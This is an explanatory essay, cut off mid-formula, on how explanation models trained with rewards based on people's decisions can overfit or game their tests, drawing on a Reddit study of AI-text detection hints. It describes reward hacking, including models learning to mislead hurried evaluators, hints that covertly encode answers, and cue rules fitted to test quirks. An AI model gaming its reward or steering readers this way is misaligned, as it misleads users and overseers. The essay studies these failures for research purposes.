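# How explanations rewarded for improving people's decisions come to fit the test: fixed recipients, fixed test sets and the remedies

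## What does it mean to reward an explanation by the decisions it leads to, and where can the reward go wrong?

In AI research, an explanation is whatever accompanies a system's output to help a person judge it, such as a written argument, a list of clues or a few similar cases. Developers can train a language model to write explanations by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many candidates, each candidate receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the model towards the kind that scored higher. Usually the reward has depended on which explanation people, or a model that imitates them, like better. A newer approach uses an outcome-grounded reward, which depends on the decision a person makes after reading the explanation. This person, called the recipient, decides a question with a known right answer, and the reward depends on whether the decision was correct.

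In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether thousands of posts were written by a human or an AI. In one short Reddit post, written by GPT 5.4, a student has to build a processor from scratch in Quartus, a chip-design program. The professor never taught the tools, and a scholarship depends on the grade. Explanation models wrote hints about what to look for in the post. One model pointed to "carefully balanced disclaimers", such as the line about not wanting anyone else to do the project. Another pointed to "emotional authenticity and personal vulnerability in tone". Both hints sound sensible, but the first suggests that an AI wrote the post and the second suggests that a human did. The second, misleading hint came from a model trained with a reward for hints that an AI judge preferred.

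### From approval to correct decisions

Researchers had reasons to distrust approval years before the Reddit study. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment in which people looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a stated share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right three times in four, recommended an answer and explained it. For half the meals the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and for the other half it showed four plates the AI classed as similar. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds, 68% found the ingredient lists more helpful and 65% trusted them more. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates but only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists. When the AI was right,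 they did about equally well with both. A training run that rewarded preference would have moved towards ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides weaker evidence for the same point. High-school graduates judged AI answers, half of them wrong, to exam problems that were too hard for them. They most often rated explanations "helpful" when these argued only for the answer (83% of responses), but their judgements were slightly better when they saw arguments for and against it (60.4% correct, compared with 58.3%). People shown the model's raw reasoning judged less accurately when they found it helpful (55.8% correct) than when they did not (66.7%). Palod and colleagues caution against reading much into this gap, because most of the reasoning that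 people found unhelpful happened to accompany wrong answers. With 25 people per condition, the study supports the claim that higher helpfulness ratings don't always go with more accurate judgements, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

Explanations, as people have designed them so far, seldom improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from adding an explanation. If the goal is better decisions, it makes sense to train for them directly.

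### The objective and what stands in for it

Guo and Hullman also worked on the Reddit study, and the objective there follows their decision-theoretic approach. Before anyone can say what an explanation is worth, someone has to fix what the recipient can do, what the truth might be, how good each action is given each truth, and how likely the different cases are. With those in place, the quantity that Shu and colleagues set out to maximise is, as a single sum,

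$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x,\,y,\,e,\,a} D(x,y)\;\pi_\theta(e\mid x)\;P_H(a\mid x,e)\;U(a,y)$$

Here *x* is a case (the post), *y* is the truth about it, and *D* is the mix of cases. The explanation model π, with adjustable parameters θ, produces an explanation *e*. A person from the target population then takes an action *a*, and *P_H* gives the probability of each action in that population, given the case and explanation. *U* is the utility, which in the Reddit task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum weights each utility by the probability of its combination of case, explanation and action, so *J* is the average utility of people's decisions. In the Reddit task, this is the probability that a random person answers correctly when shown a random post with a hint from the model.

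*P_H* matters more in this formula than it seems to. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner, who has the case and the AI's prediction and knows how both relate to the truth, gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it only rearranges information the reasoner already has. Such an explanation can raise *J* only because real people fall short of that ideal, each in their own way. In an older experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive became about 10 percentage points more accurate when a heatmap highlighted the important words, and about 7 points more accurate when it highlighted random words. An outcome-grounded reward would have gone up for both.

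Nobody can compute *J*, because it covers people who have not yet read an explanation and cases that have not yet come up. Every training run therefore substitutes measurable quantities at three points in the formula.

Developers replace the population with a recipient pool, the particular group whose decisions produce the reward. Shu and colleagues used unpaid visitors to a public research website and collected no demographic information. They recruited people for their final test from "the same target population", in effect more people like those visitors. Because human decisions are slow and training needs a great many of them, the reward often comes from a recipient simulator, a model that predicts what the pool would decide. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that any judgement of an explanation's quality holds only for a specific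 group of readers. If they are right, explanations that score well with website visitors may not help forum moderators or teachers marking essays.

Developers use a set of test items with known answers to stand in for all future cases. The Reddit items were English posts of 50 to 250 words from before ChatGPT's release, and for each one the researchers had GPT 5.4 write a counterpart from a summary. Their prompt forbade bullet points, emojis and words in groups of three. The final test used posts held out of training, but these came from the same forum, and their counterparts were written with the same prompt. A hint that works well on GPT 5.4's writing under those instructions could be useless on another model's, and the test would not show it.

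The remaining choice is the decision distribution, meaning the mix of cases, error rates, time limits and stakes under which people decide. In the Reddit task, half the posts were machine-written and both kinds of mistake counted equally. The meal experiment gives a sense of how much such choices matter. Given the accuracies that Buçinca and colleagues report, people do about equally well with either kind of explanation when the AI errs one time in four (73% correct with ingredient lists, 74% with similar plates). Similar plates would lead by six points if the AI erred half the time, but ingredient lists would lead slightly if it erred one time in ten, with the order changing at about one error in six. That crossing point is unreliable, because the small lead of ingredient lists when the AI was correct was not statistically significant, and people would probably read differently if the AI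 were more reliable. Still, with an accurate enough AI in the test, even a reward based on decisions could have favoured the explanations that hid errors.

Stakes have a similar effect. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Finding a disease is worth 1, a needless biopsy is worth 0, and not doing a biopsy is worth ε, a value between 0 and 1. The biopsy is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of disease exceeds ε. An explanation that makes unsure physicians more likely to order a biopsy tends to improve decisions when ε is 0.1 and worsen them when ε is 0.8.

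### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse" when someone starts to use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation breaking the statistical link between a goal and the measure that stands in for it. Here the goal is *J* and the measure is *J* with its three substitutes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

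Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variant. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for favorable noise. Suppose four recipients judge each explanation, and every explanation in fact leads 60% of people to the right answer. The chance that all four get it right is 0.6 to the fourth power, or 13%, so among eight equally good candidates about one will look perfect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the noise, while Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no one can avoid it. The two claims are compatible, because the correction gives a better estimate of the winner's quality, but the winner was still selected partly for its noise.

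In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal fails. Suppose a recipient simulator is fitted to explanations with two to five hints, a range in which more hints went with better decisions. Training against it then produces explanations with twenty hints. Real readers give up halfway, but the simulator has no data on explanations that long and still predicts success. The relationship can fail suddenly, which makes the failure harder to foresee than the effect of plain noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that over-optimising can be useless or harmful to the goal, depending on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when the distribution is long-tailed. For explanations, the worrying case would be one where most receive roughly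 the reward they deserve and a rare few receive far more.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure and a goal are correlated, but the optimiser raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, and training produces longer answers that are no better. The same could happen with quotations. Writers who spot a real clue in a post usually quote it in their hint, and readers of that hint usually decide well. A simulator fitted to those decisions could learn to predict good decisions whenever a hint contains quotation marks, and the explanation model could then fill its hints with quotations that contain no clue.

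Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Suppose a bank will buy an explanation system if loan officers on a test panel decide well with it, but the vendor would rather have officers who accept its recommendations. If the vendor knows what kinds of cases the panel gets, it can write candid explanations for those and persuasive ones for the rest. Whether an explanation model could do this on its own is a separate question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects out of its experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak to deliberately manipulate the measure they were scored on. Ordinary training can also produce text that looks manipulative without any intent, because that text scored well.

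### Luck and exploited weakness

For someone who has to check a trained explanation model, these mechanisms sort into two problems that call for different tests. Write *S_train* for the score on the recipients and items that the training used, and *S_pool* for the score that the same explanations would get on average from fresh recipients and items out of the same sources. Then

$$S_{\text{train}} - J = (S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{pool}}) + (S_{\text{pool}} - J)$$

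The difference between *S_train* and *S_pool* is overfitting, a gain on the people or items used for selection that does not appear on fresh ones. It shrinks with more data, and a fresh sample reveals it. The difference between *S_pool* and *J* comes from a real feature of the pool, so a fresh sample from the same pool won't reveal it. With invented numbers, a score of 70% in training might fall to 66% with new volunteers from the same website and to 56% with moderators at work. Rerunning the study with new volunteers would reveal the four-point drop but not the further ten-point drop.

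In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading questions and programming problems, using stand-ins for human approval as the reward. After training, evaluators working under a time limit approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The study recruited these evaluators separately, so luck with particular judges would not explain the gain. The models seemed to have learned to exploit blind spots that hurried people share. The finding is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of it to bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim.

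An outcome-grounded reward removes that gain anyway, because a recipient who accepts a wrong answer lowers the score. But the explainer can still keep a habit that happens to lead this pool of recipients to the right answer. Suppose the website's volunteers believe that machines never make typing errors. For a human-written post with a typo, a hint that points to the typo will then work better than any other, and it will keep working on each new batch of volunteers. Moderators who know that a model can produce typos on request will dismiss the hint.

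### Scores that left the reader out

Goodhart's law has come up in explanation research before, with automatic scores. Schuff and colleagues studied HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and pick out the sentences that support the answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by how closely their answers and supporting sentences match the ones human annotators marked. Crowdworkers rated the output of ten submitted systems, and over successive twelve-month windows the correlation between score and ratings fell from moderately positive to weak and in places negative. The evidence is limited, since it covers only ten systems over several years and relies on ratings, which have their own problems. But one would expect such a decline once teams start building for the score.

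*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) deliberately inflates comprehensiveness, a score for explanations that highlight the words behind a model's prediction. The score is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence after the highlighted words are removed, since removing words that mattered should lower that confidence. The paper adds a wrapper around the model that detects whether an input is a whole document or text with words removed. The wrapper passes whole documents to the original model and reports zero confidence for text with words removed. On film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness for one highlighting method from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing any prediction or highlight on the original reviews. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than any of the real methods scored without it.

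Scoring real decisions stops this trick because the recipient never sees the leftovers, so the same prediction with the same highlights leads to the same decision and the same reward. Tricks that work through the recipient remain possible. In a borderline case, Hsia and colleagues also beat a benchmark designed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, using explanations that did encode it. For example, a highlighter could mark a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. A newcomer wouldn't know what the comma meant. But Shu and colleagues' volunteers saw the right answer after each decision while the training data was being collected, and someone who gets that feedback for twenty posts in a row can learn the code.

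## What happened when a model was trained on 21,000 human decisions?

The Reddit hints quoted earlier come from Shu and colleagues' full trial of an outcome-grounded reward, using a method they call HD-RL. They collected posts, had language models write hints about them, and recorded what volunteers decided after reading the hints. They then fitted a recipient simulator to those decisions and used it to reward a new explanation model. In a final experiment, they compared that model's hints with those from three models trained on other rewards.

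### The posts and the hints

The researchers scraped 10,000 Reddit posts and kept 2,260 after filtering for language and length. GPT-5.4 wrote a counterpart for each post, which brought the total to 4,520 texts. The researchers used 60% of the texts to collect human decisions, 25% to train the explanation model and 15% for the final experiment. Each post and its counterpart went into the same portion.

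Every hint is a list of two to six bullet points, each beginning "Look for", some with a short quotation from the post. Hints never give a verdict. Shu and colleagues chose this format because people tend to adopt an AI's answer, and because a list of things to look for should send readers back to the post. In the first round, three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1) each wrote a hint for every text, using examples annotated by experts. For each text, the researchers kept the two hints that differed most in meaning, which let them see whether changing the hint changed people's decisions.

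### Four months of decisions

The study ran on Northwestern University's public web page *AI or Human?*, where adult volunteers read a post with the hint in a box below it and clicked "Human-written" or "AI-written". Over four months, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 texts. The average volunteer judged about nine posts, and about four decisions were made on each pairing of a text with a hint.

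With these first-round hints, people were right 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance. They recognised 61.2% of the human-written posts but only 41.2% of the machine-written ones, so they must have answered "human" about 60% of the time. GPT-5.4 had written the machine-written posts, yet people did worst on them when given its hints (37% correct, against 42% with Claude's hints and 47% with Gemini's).

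The likely reason is that the hints kept pointing to informality and personal detail, whether a human or an AI had written the post. One hint, on a post by a biology graduate looking for work, was to look for "personal pronouns and first-person references". People already rely on that cue. In Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, 4,600 participants judged online self-descriptions. They tended to take first-person wording and family topics as signs of a human author, although neither was associated with human authorship in the data. A hint that repeats such a belief probably makes readers more confident in it.

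### From decisions to a reward

Training requires scores for many thousands of new hints, far more than volunteers could read, so the researchers built the simulator on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight language model with 27 billion parameters. They fed it a post together with a hint and took the 5,120 numbers from its last layer. Five small neural networks learned to turn those numbers into the probability that a reader would answer "AI", and the simulator averages their predictions. The researchers left Qwen itself unchanged because training the whole model on 21,000 decisions would risk overfitting.

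The simulator's predictions were 71.0% accurate on unseen texts, compared with 60.8% for a version given the post without the hint. This difference matters more for training than the 71.0% does, because training compares hints for the same post, and a simulator that used only the post would give them all the same score.

People disagree about the same post with the same hint, so no simulator could predict every decision. Shu and colleagues estimate the ceiling by taking the more common answer for each pairing of post and hint, which matches 72.9% of decisions. The simulator's 71.0% is close to that, but the estimate is doubtful because they chose the more common answer from the same four or so decisions on which they then scored it. Even if every decision were a coin toss, the majority answer among four would match 69% of them on average. By the same arithmetic, assuming four independent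 decisions per pairing, 72.9% on the old decisions corresponds to a ceiling of at most about 67% on new ones. The simulator should then not have been able to reach 71.0%. Perhaps that figure counts matches with each pairing's majority answer instead of with individual decisions, since the accuracy formula in the paper's appendix fits either reading. The final experiment with real readers is better evidence for the simulator than its closeness to this ceiling.

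For a post whose true author is known, let *q* be the simulator's probability that a reader of the hint decides correctly. The reward is

$$r = \max\{1 + \log q,\; -5\}$$

A hint that leaves readers at 50% gets a reward of 0.31. One that raises them to 90% gets 0.89, and one that drops them to 10% gets −1.30. Because the reward is logarithmic, a misleading hint lowers it much more than an equally helpful hint raises it. A floor of −5 keeps a single extreme prediction from dominating. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithmic reward is a stand-in for accuracy and that nobody has compared it with rewarding *q* directly.

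Training subtracts two penalties from the reward. The first grows with length, at 0.001 per token (a word or piece of a word), so a 100-token hint loses 0.1, roughly what it would gain by raising readers' accuracy from 50% to 55%. The second grows as the explanation model drifts from the original Qwen. It protects against extremal Goodhart, in which training moves into a region where the simulator has no data, but only partly, because the simulator learned from hints by GPT, Claude and Gemini rather than Qwen. The strict format probably makes Qwen's hints more like theirs.

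The explanation model, also a copy of Qwen 3.6, then wrote eight hints for each training post. The simulator scored the hints, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight, so a hint got no credit just because its post was easy.

The reward depends on the correct answer, but the explanation model sees only the post. To score well, it has to pick up from the post which answer the reader should give. Qwen is good at this; another copy, trained to answer the question itself, was right on 85.7% of test posts. The explanation model can therefore earn a high reward by inferring the answer and wording the hint so that readers choose it.

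### The final experiment

For the last stage, the researchers recruited 693 volunteers, randomly assigned each to receive hints from one of four models, and collected 7,455 decisions on the 678 unseen texts. All four started from the same Qwen 3.6 model and differed in what their training rewarded.

In the preference baseline, Qwen picked the better of the two first-round hints for each text, and training then made the explanation model more likely to write hints like the chosen ones. In the own-answer baseline, the model wrote a hint followed by its own verdict on the post, and received +1 if the verdict was right and −1 if it was wrong, so the reward did not depend on any reader. The simulated-decision baseline was the same as HD-RL except that Qwen made the 21,263 decisions when prompted to judge each post with its hint.

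| What the training rewarded | People | Correct on human-written posts | Correct on machine-written posts | Estimated accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human decisions (HD-RL) | 230 | 68.0% | 63.0% | 63.7% |
| Predicted decisions of a language model | 136 | 61.2% | 49.1% | 55.1% |
| The model's own answer | 119 | 59.0% | 47.3% | 54.6% |
| An AI judge's preference | 208 | 57.7% | 45.7% | 51.0% |

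The last column comes from a statistical model that adjusts for each text's difficulty and each participant's ability. Without that adjustment, the figure for HD-RL is 65.6%. HD-RL's gain over every baseline is statistically clear. Its 95% interval is 60.4% to 66.8%, compared with 50.9% to 59.2% for the best baseline.

Most of HD-RL's advantage comes from machine-written posts, where it beat the nearest baseline by about 14 points. On human-written posts the lead was 7 points, and the adjusted difference from two of the three baselines could be due to chance. Readers given the baselines' hints still answered "human" too often, a bias that HD-RL's hints largely removed.

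Shu and colleagues attribute the uneven group sizes (230, 208, 136 and 119) to random assignment, but a fair four-way draw would produce groups this uneven less than once in a billion tries. The draw may have given the four conditions different odds, which would be harmless. Or some visitors may have left before making a decision and not been counted, which could bias the comparison if certain hints put off certain people. Those who stayed made similar numbers of decisions in every group (10.2 to 11.6 on average), and only strongly selective quitting would create a gap of nearly nine points.

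The experiment also had no group that read hints from the original Qwen, before this training. The closest baseline is the 51.3% from the first round, but that figure comes from other models' hints, other posts and an earlier set of volunteers. The randomised comparison shows that training on human decisions gave better hints than training on the three alternatives, but not how much any of the four kinds of training changed the original model's hints.

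### Why a language model made a poor substitute for readers

The simulated-decision baseline is the most informative of the three because it differs from HD-RL only in the source of the decisions. If it had matched HD-RL, researchers would not need to recruit thousands of volunteers.

Qwen, standing in for human readers, was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people on the same posts and hints. Its decisions were also far more consistent, matching the more common answer for each pairing of post and hint 95.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% for people's. The simulator fitted to Qwen's decisions had a lower prediction error than the one fitted to people's, and its probabilities were better calibrated. A developer comparing only those scores would have chosen the Qwen simulator, but it led to worse hints.

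Shu and colleagues suggest that Qwen already knows enough to spot machine-written text, whereas people need the hint. If so, the simulated reader would often decide correctly whichever hint it got. Eight candidate hints for the same post would then get nearly the same reward, which would give little signal for training. This explanation is a guess, but the sample hints fit it. For the machine-written post about the Quartus project, the model trained on simulated decisions pointed to "emotional vulnerability phrases" and "informal conversational fillers", which would lead most people to the wrong answer.

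The problem may grow as models improve. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a document's prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Without further adjustment, the newer model is a worse stand-in for a person who is right half the time.

Researchers have found similar distortions where the model has no such advantage. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that replaced participants with language models. The simulated answers tended to vary less than human ones, and differences between experimental conditions were larger on average. Even a model that predicts most individual answers correctly can distort a comparison if its errors correlate with what is being compared, which in HD-RL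 is the hint. If the simulator consistently overrated a certain kind of hint, training would produce more hints of that kind.

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used language models in place of people to try to reproduce an experiment in which participants saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best open-weight model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average, and one small model chose to look the answer up every time. These models are older and mostly smaller than today's best, so the size of the error may not carry over to newer models.

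### How the wording of a hint can carry an answer

Hints are not allowed to state a verdict, but they can still suggest one. Shu and colleagues illustrate this with a machine-written post whose narrator is about to start a job in embedded systems and is "pumped but pretty nervous too". One possible hint is to look for "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", with that phrase from the post quoted as an example. Another is to look for "informal emotive language", with "pumped" and "nervous" as examples. Although both hints quote the same part of the post, the first suggests that a machine wrote it and the second that a person did.

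To see how much this matters, the researchers sorted the first-round hints by whether their vocabulary suggested a machine ("balanced", "calibrated", "polished") or a person ("awkward", "typo", "imperfection"). On machine-written posts, people were right 65.3% of the time when the hint suggested a machine and 37.3% when it suggested a person.

This comparison is observational, because nobody assigned the two kinds of hint at random. A post that reads like a machine's will tend to attract hints about its polish, and readers might have recognised it without any hint, so the posts themselves probably account for some of the 28-point gap. The sorting of hints into two groups is also rough. Accuracy on all machine-written posts was 41.2%, close to the lower figure, which suggests that few decisions followed a hint from the machine-suggesting group. But the same paper also reports that 52.8% of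 the hints on these posts used machine-suggesting words. Presumably the two counts used different criteria, or many hints mixed both vocabularies.

The same sorting helps to explain why the preference baseline was weak. When the AI judge chose between two hints, it picked one that suggested a human author 83.6% of the time for machine-written posts and 91.1% of the time for human-written posts. Its preference hardly depended on who had written the post, so the training taught the explanation model to make almost every post sound human.

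HD-RL's own hints use different vocabulary for different posts. For the machine-written Quartus post, they mention "carefully balanced disclaimers", "emotionally calibrated appeals" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences", using four words from the researchers' list of machine-suggesting vocabulary. For a human-written post by an unemployed graduate, they mention "grammatical awkwardness". The hint for a business graduate's human-written post lists "self-corrections, hedging, and imperfect wording". The hint for a machine-written post in the voice of a construction worker who wants to move into tech also lists hedging, but alongside "balanced contrast between confidence and uncertainty" and "neatly organized requests". Because hedging appears in both hints, a reader has to rely on the adjectives around it to tell which post is which.

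The model may have learned that GPT-5.4's hedges come in neat pairs and people's don't, in which case "balanced" describes something a careful reader can check. Or it may have learned that volunteers click "AI-written" when they see the word "balanced", and used the word wherever Qwen predicted that a machine wrote the post. Training would reward both equally, and both would raise accuracy on new posts with new volunteers. The experiment therefore shows that people's decisions improved, but neither that result nor the few hints printed in the paper can establish whether the explanation model games its readers.

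Shu and colleagues report that people reached 65.6% with the trained hints, but they do not report what the simulator predicted. Without that prediction, we cannot tell how far the simulator overrated the hints, which would be a direct measure of the Goodhart effect.

### What the final test held out

No post or counterpart of a post appeared in more than one portion of the data, so the final texts were new and the gain can't come from hints fitted to particular posts. The 693 people were also a new sample, although the site identified first-round volunteers only by a browser token and would not have recognised someone who returned on another device. In terms of the earlier split between *S_train* and *J*, the study measures something close to *S_pool*, the score on fresh cases and people from the same sources, but does not measure the gap *S_pool* − *J*.

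Everything else was the same as in training. The volunteers came from the same population, people who had chosen to spend time on a site about spotting fakes. The hints kept the "Look for" format, and half the posts were again machine-written. A different mix of posts would change the overall gain, because HD-RL's advantage was larger on machine-written ones.

The paper gives too little scrutiny to how the machine-written posts were made. When GPT-5.4 wrote them, it saw only a summary of at most three sentences, not the original post. It had to write up to 250 words, so it had few particulars to draw on unless it made them up. HD-RL's hints on the Quartus post mention "generic academic-context phrasing" and "broad technical references without concrete procedural details", whereas its hints on human-written posts praise "highly specific autobiographical details". Those cues may work mainly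 because GPT-5.4 wrote from summaries. Nobody has tested this, but much of the machine-assisted text that people meet starts from a person's own draft and keeps its particulars. In Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, 214 people judged real LinkedIn posts and versions that an AI had refined. Without hints, they were right 49% of the time and assumed a human author when unsure. A hint about missing detail would probably not have helped them.

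People saw a hint with every post in both rounds, so the study did not measure their accuracy without hints. Other experiments suggest that it would be low. Participants in the three main experiments of Jakesch and colleagues were right 50 to 52% of the time. In Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Czech speakers who saw a human-written and a machine-written text side by side picked the right one 55.4% of the time. HD-RL's 63.7% is therefore probably better than people would do without hints, though those experiments used different texts, readers and tasks. It is unclear whether the baselines were also better. People were right 51.0% of the time with the hints that an AI judge preferred, so those hints may have had no effect or made people less accurate.

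The Czech study also had a group that received no explanations but learned the right answer after every pair. That group reached 65.1%, about what HD-RL's readers achieved with hints. Jakesch and colleagues gave some participants the same kind of feedback and saw no benefit (51.2%), so the effect seems to depend on the texts or the readers. In the Reddit study, volunteers in the first round were told the right answer after each decision. In the final round, accuracy rose slowly as people judged more posts, enough to take someone from 60% to about 64% over twenty posts. Practice of this sort can't explain HD-RL's lead, because people in all four groups could improve, but it makes it harder to credit the hints alone for the 63.7%.

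The final round also didn't end with a set of posts for volunteers to judge without hints. Such a set would distinguish between the two readings of "balanced". Volunteers who had learned to notice tidy hedges in the posts should keep some of their accuracy without the hints, while those who had been following the adjectives should do about as well as if they had never had hints.

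## How can an explanation raise the score without teaching anything that lasts?

Even if volunteers really learned to spot tidy hedges, the skill would help them only against writers who hedge the way GPT-5.4 does. An explanation that scores well in training can fail to help people once it is taken away or when they meet a new kind of case, and these are separate problems.

Suppose someone has to decide whether an AI has solved a maths word problem correctly. An explanation could show them how to put the AI's answer back into the problem and see whether the numbers fit. This method is sound because it depends on what makes an answer right. Or the explanation could point out that the solution contains phrases like "roughly" and "should be about", which are more common in wrong solutions. That teaches a cue rule, a shortcut that works only where the cue happens to correlate with the truth.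 Or it could say that the third step deserves a second look. If the explanation model writes this only when it predicts that the solution is wrong, the sentence is a hint at the answer, and the reader can decide correctly without looking at the third step.

An outcome-grounded reward gives a method, a cue rule and a hint the same score if they lead equal numbers of readers to the right decision on the test items. The method will often score lower, because readers who redo a calculation sometimes make mistakes or give up, while readers can follow a cue or a hint at a glance.

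### A worked example

In an invented example, readers who get the careful method are right on 70% of items, whether or not the items come from the test. Readers who get the cue rule are right on 80% of test items, because the team that wrote the wrong solutions happened to write them vaguely. On other items, vague wording has no such link to mistakes, and these readers are right only 45% of the time. Training on the test score therefore moves towards the cue rule, which scores ten points higher than the method on the test but leaves readers 25 points less accurate on other items.

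Developers might respond by adding some of those other items to the test. If these make up a share *f* of it, the cue rule scores

$$0.80\,(1-f) + 0.45\,f = 0.80 - 0.35\,f$$

while the method stays at 0.70. The two are equal when *f* is 2/7, or about 29%. With one such item in ten the cue rule still scores 76.5%, and with one in five it scores 73%. Only at about three in ten (69.5%) does training switch to the method. A developer who adds a few awkward items as a safeguard will therefore see the score drop and may think the safeguard is working, although training still selects the same explanations.

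The formula also applies outside the test. If fewer than 29% of the cases people will face are of the other kind, the cue rule leads to better decisions than the method, so training selected the better of the two. The harm comes from a mismatch between the share of these cases in the test and their share in use.

All this assumes that the explanation model has to use the same style for every item. But it sees each item before it writes, so it could give the cue rule on items like the original ones and the method on the rest. On a test split evenly between the two kinds of item, it would score 75%, more than either style alone, and no number of added items would eliminate the cue rule. That is fine if the model recognises the cases where the cue really works. But if it relies on a surface feature, such as a page layout that one team of item writers always used, it will give the cue rule wherever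 that layout appears, whether or not the cue works there.

A hint can match the cue rule's score. If the explanation model is right 90% of the time, and readers take its suggestion three times in four and otherwise guess between two answers, they will be right 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 80% of the time. The table compares all three kinds of explanation, assuming that readers remember what they learned and that the model is as accurate on other items as on the test items.

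| What the explanation gives | Items like the test's, with explanation | Other items, with explanation | Items like the test's, explanation gone | Other items, explanation gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful method | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Cue rule | 80% | 45% | 80% | 45% |
| Hint at the answer | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Training uses only the first column of figures, where the method scores lowest. When the items are new but the explanation is still on the screen, the score drops for the cue rule but not for the hint. When the explanation is removed and the items are of the same kind, the hint's score drops and the cue rule's holds. The method scores higher than both only when the items are new and the explanation is gone, which is what unassisted transfer measures.

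### Where cues come from

A cue rule works only when test items resemble one another in ways unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. School tests provide examples, because states have published many of their old questions. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, uses the word "coaching" for test preparation that targets incidental features of a test. In one set of nearly identical questions, pupils could find the answer by matching "measure" and "mass" in the question with "scale" among the options. Over four years, New York's seventh-grade test included five questions meant to check whether pupils could compare numbers in scientific notation, and four of them listed four such numbers and asked for the largest. A pupil can learn to pick the number with the biggest raised digit, and to break ties by the digit in front, without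 knowing what an exponent is. That pupil would not know how to tell whether 3 × 10⁴ is more than 25,000.

Test makers have reasons to let this happen. Adapting an old question costs less than inventing a new one, and parents and teachers protest when tests are unpredictable. Similar questions also make scores easier to compare from year to year, because less of the change comes from noise. Koretz complains that the field has accepted bias in exchange for this precision. Anyone who builds a test for explanations will be tempted to do the same, since uniform items give a less noisy reward. The machine-written posts in the Reddit study are an example of such items.

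Regular patterns in the answers can serve as cues too. Eleven of New York's twelve questions on one eighth-grade percentages standard took one of two forms. Both gave a base and a percentage for the pupil to multiply, and one form then had the pupil add or subtract the result. Koretz suggests that pupils could learn to tell the two apart by words such as "total" and "new". In tests of explanations, the AI's mistakes are another source of cues, because researchers often invent them and tend to make them all in one way. A reader who has learned to spot that kind of mistake may be unable to spot any other.

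### Accuracy with help and skill afterwards

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) made up the AI's mistakes in the same way in an experiment on exercise advice, and also measured what people could do once the help was gone. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, online participants read about a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight, and had to choose the better of two sets of exercises, as judged by an exercise scientist. A simulated AI recommended one set and gave a reason, for example that pilates supports flexibility. Whenever it recommended the worse set, its reason was true but irrelevant, such as that running makes the person work as hard as they can.

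The reinforcement learning did not write these explanations. It chose, question by question, what kind of help to show: nothing, the recommendation with its reason, the reason alone, or a button that revealed the recommendation and reason on request. The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen help and recorded their answers. From these records a learning algorithm estimated which kind of help paid off best in each of 64 situations. A situation combined the topic, how well the person had done so far, whether the AI was right, and whether the person scored high or low on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone likes effortful thinking. The reward was

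$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d$$

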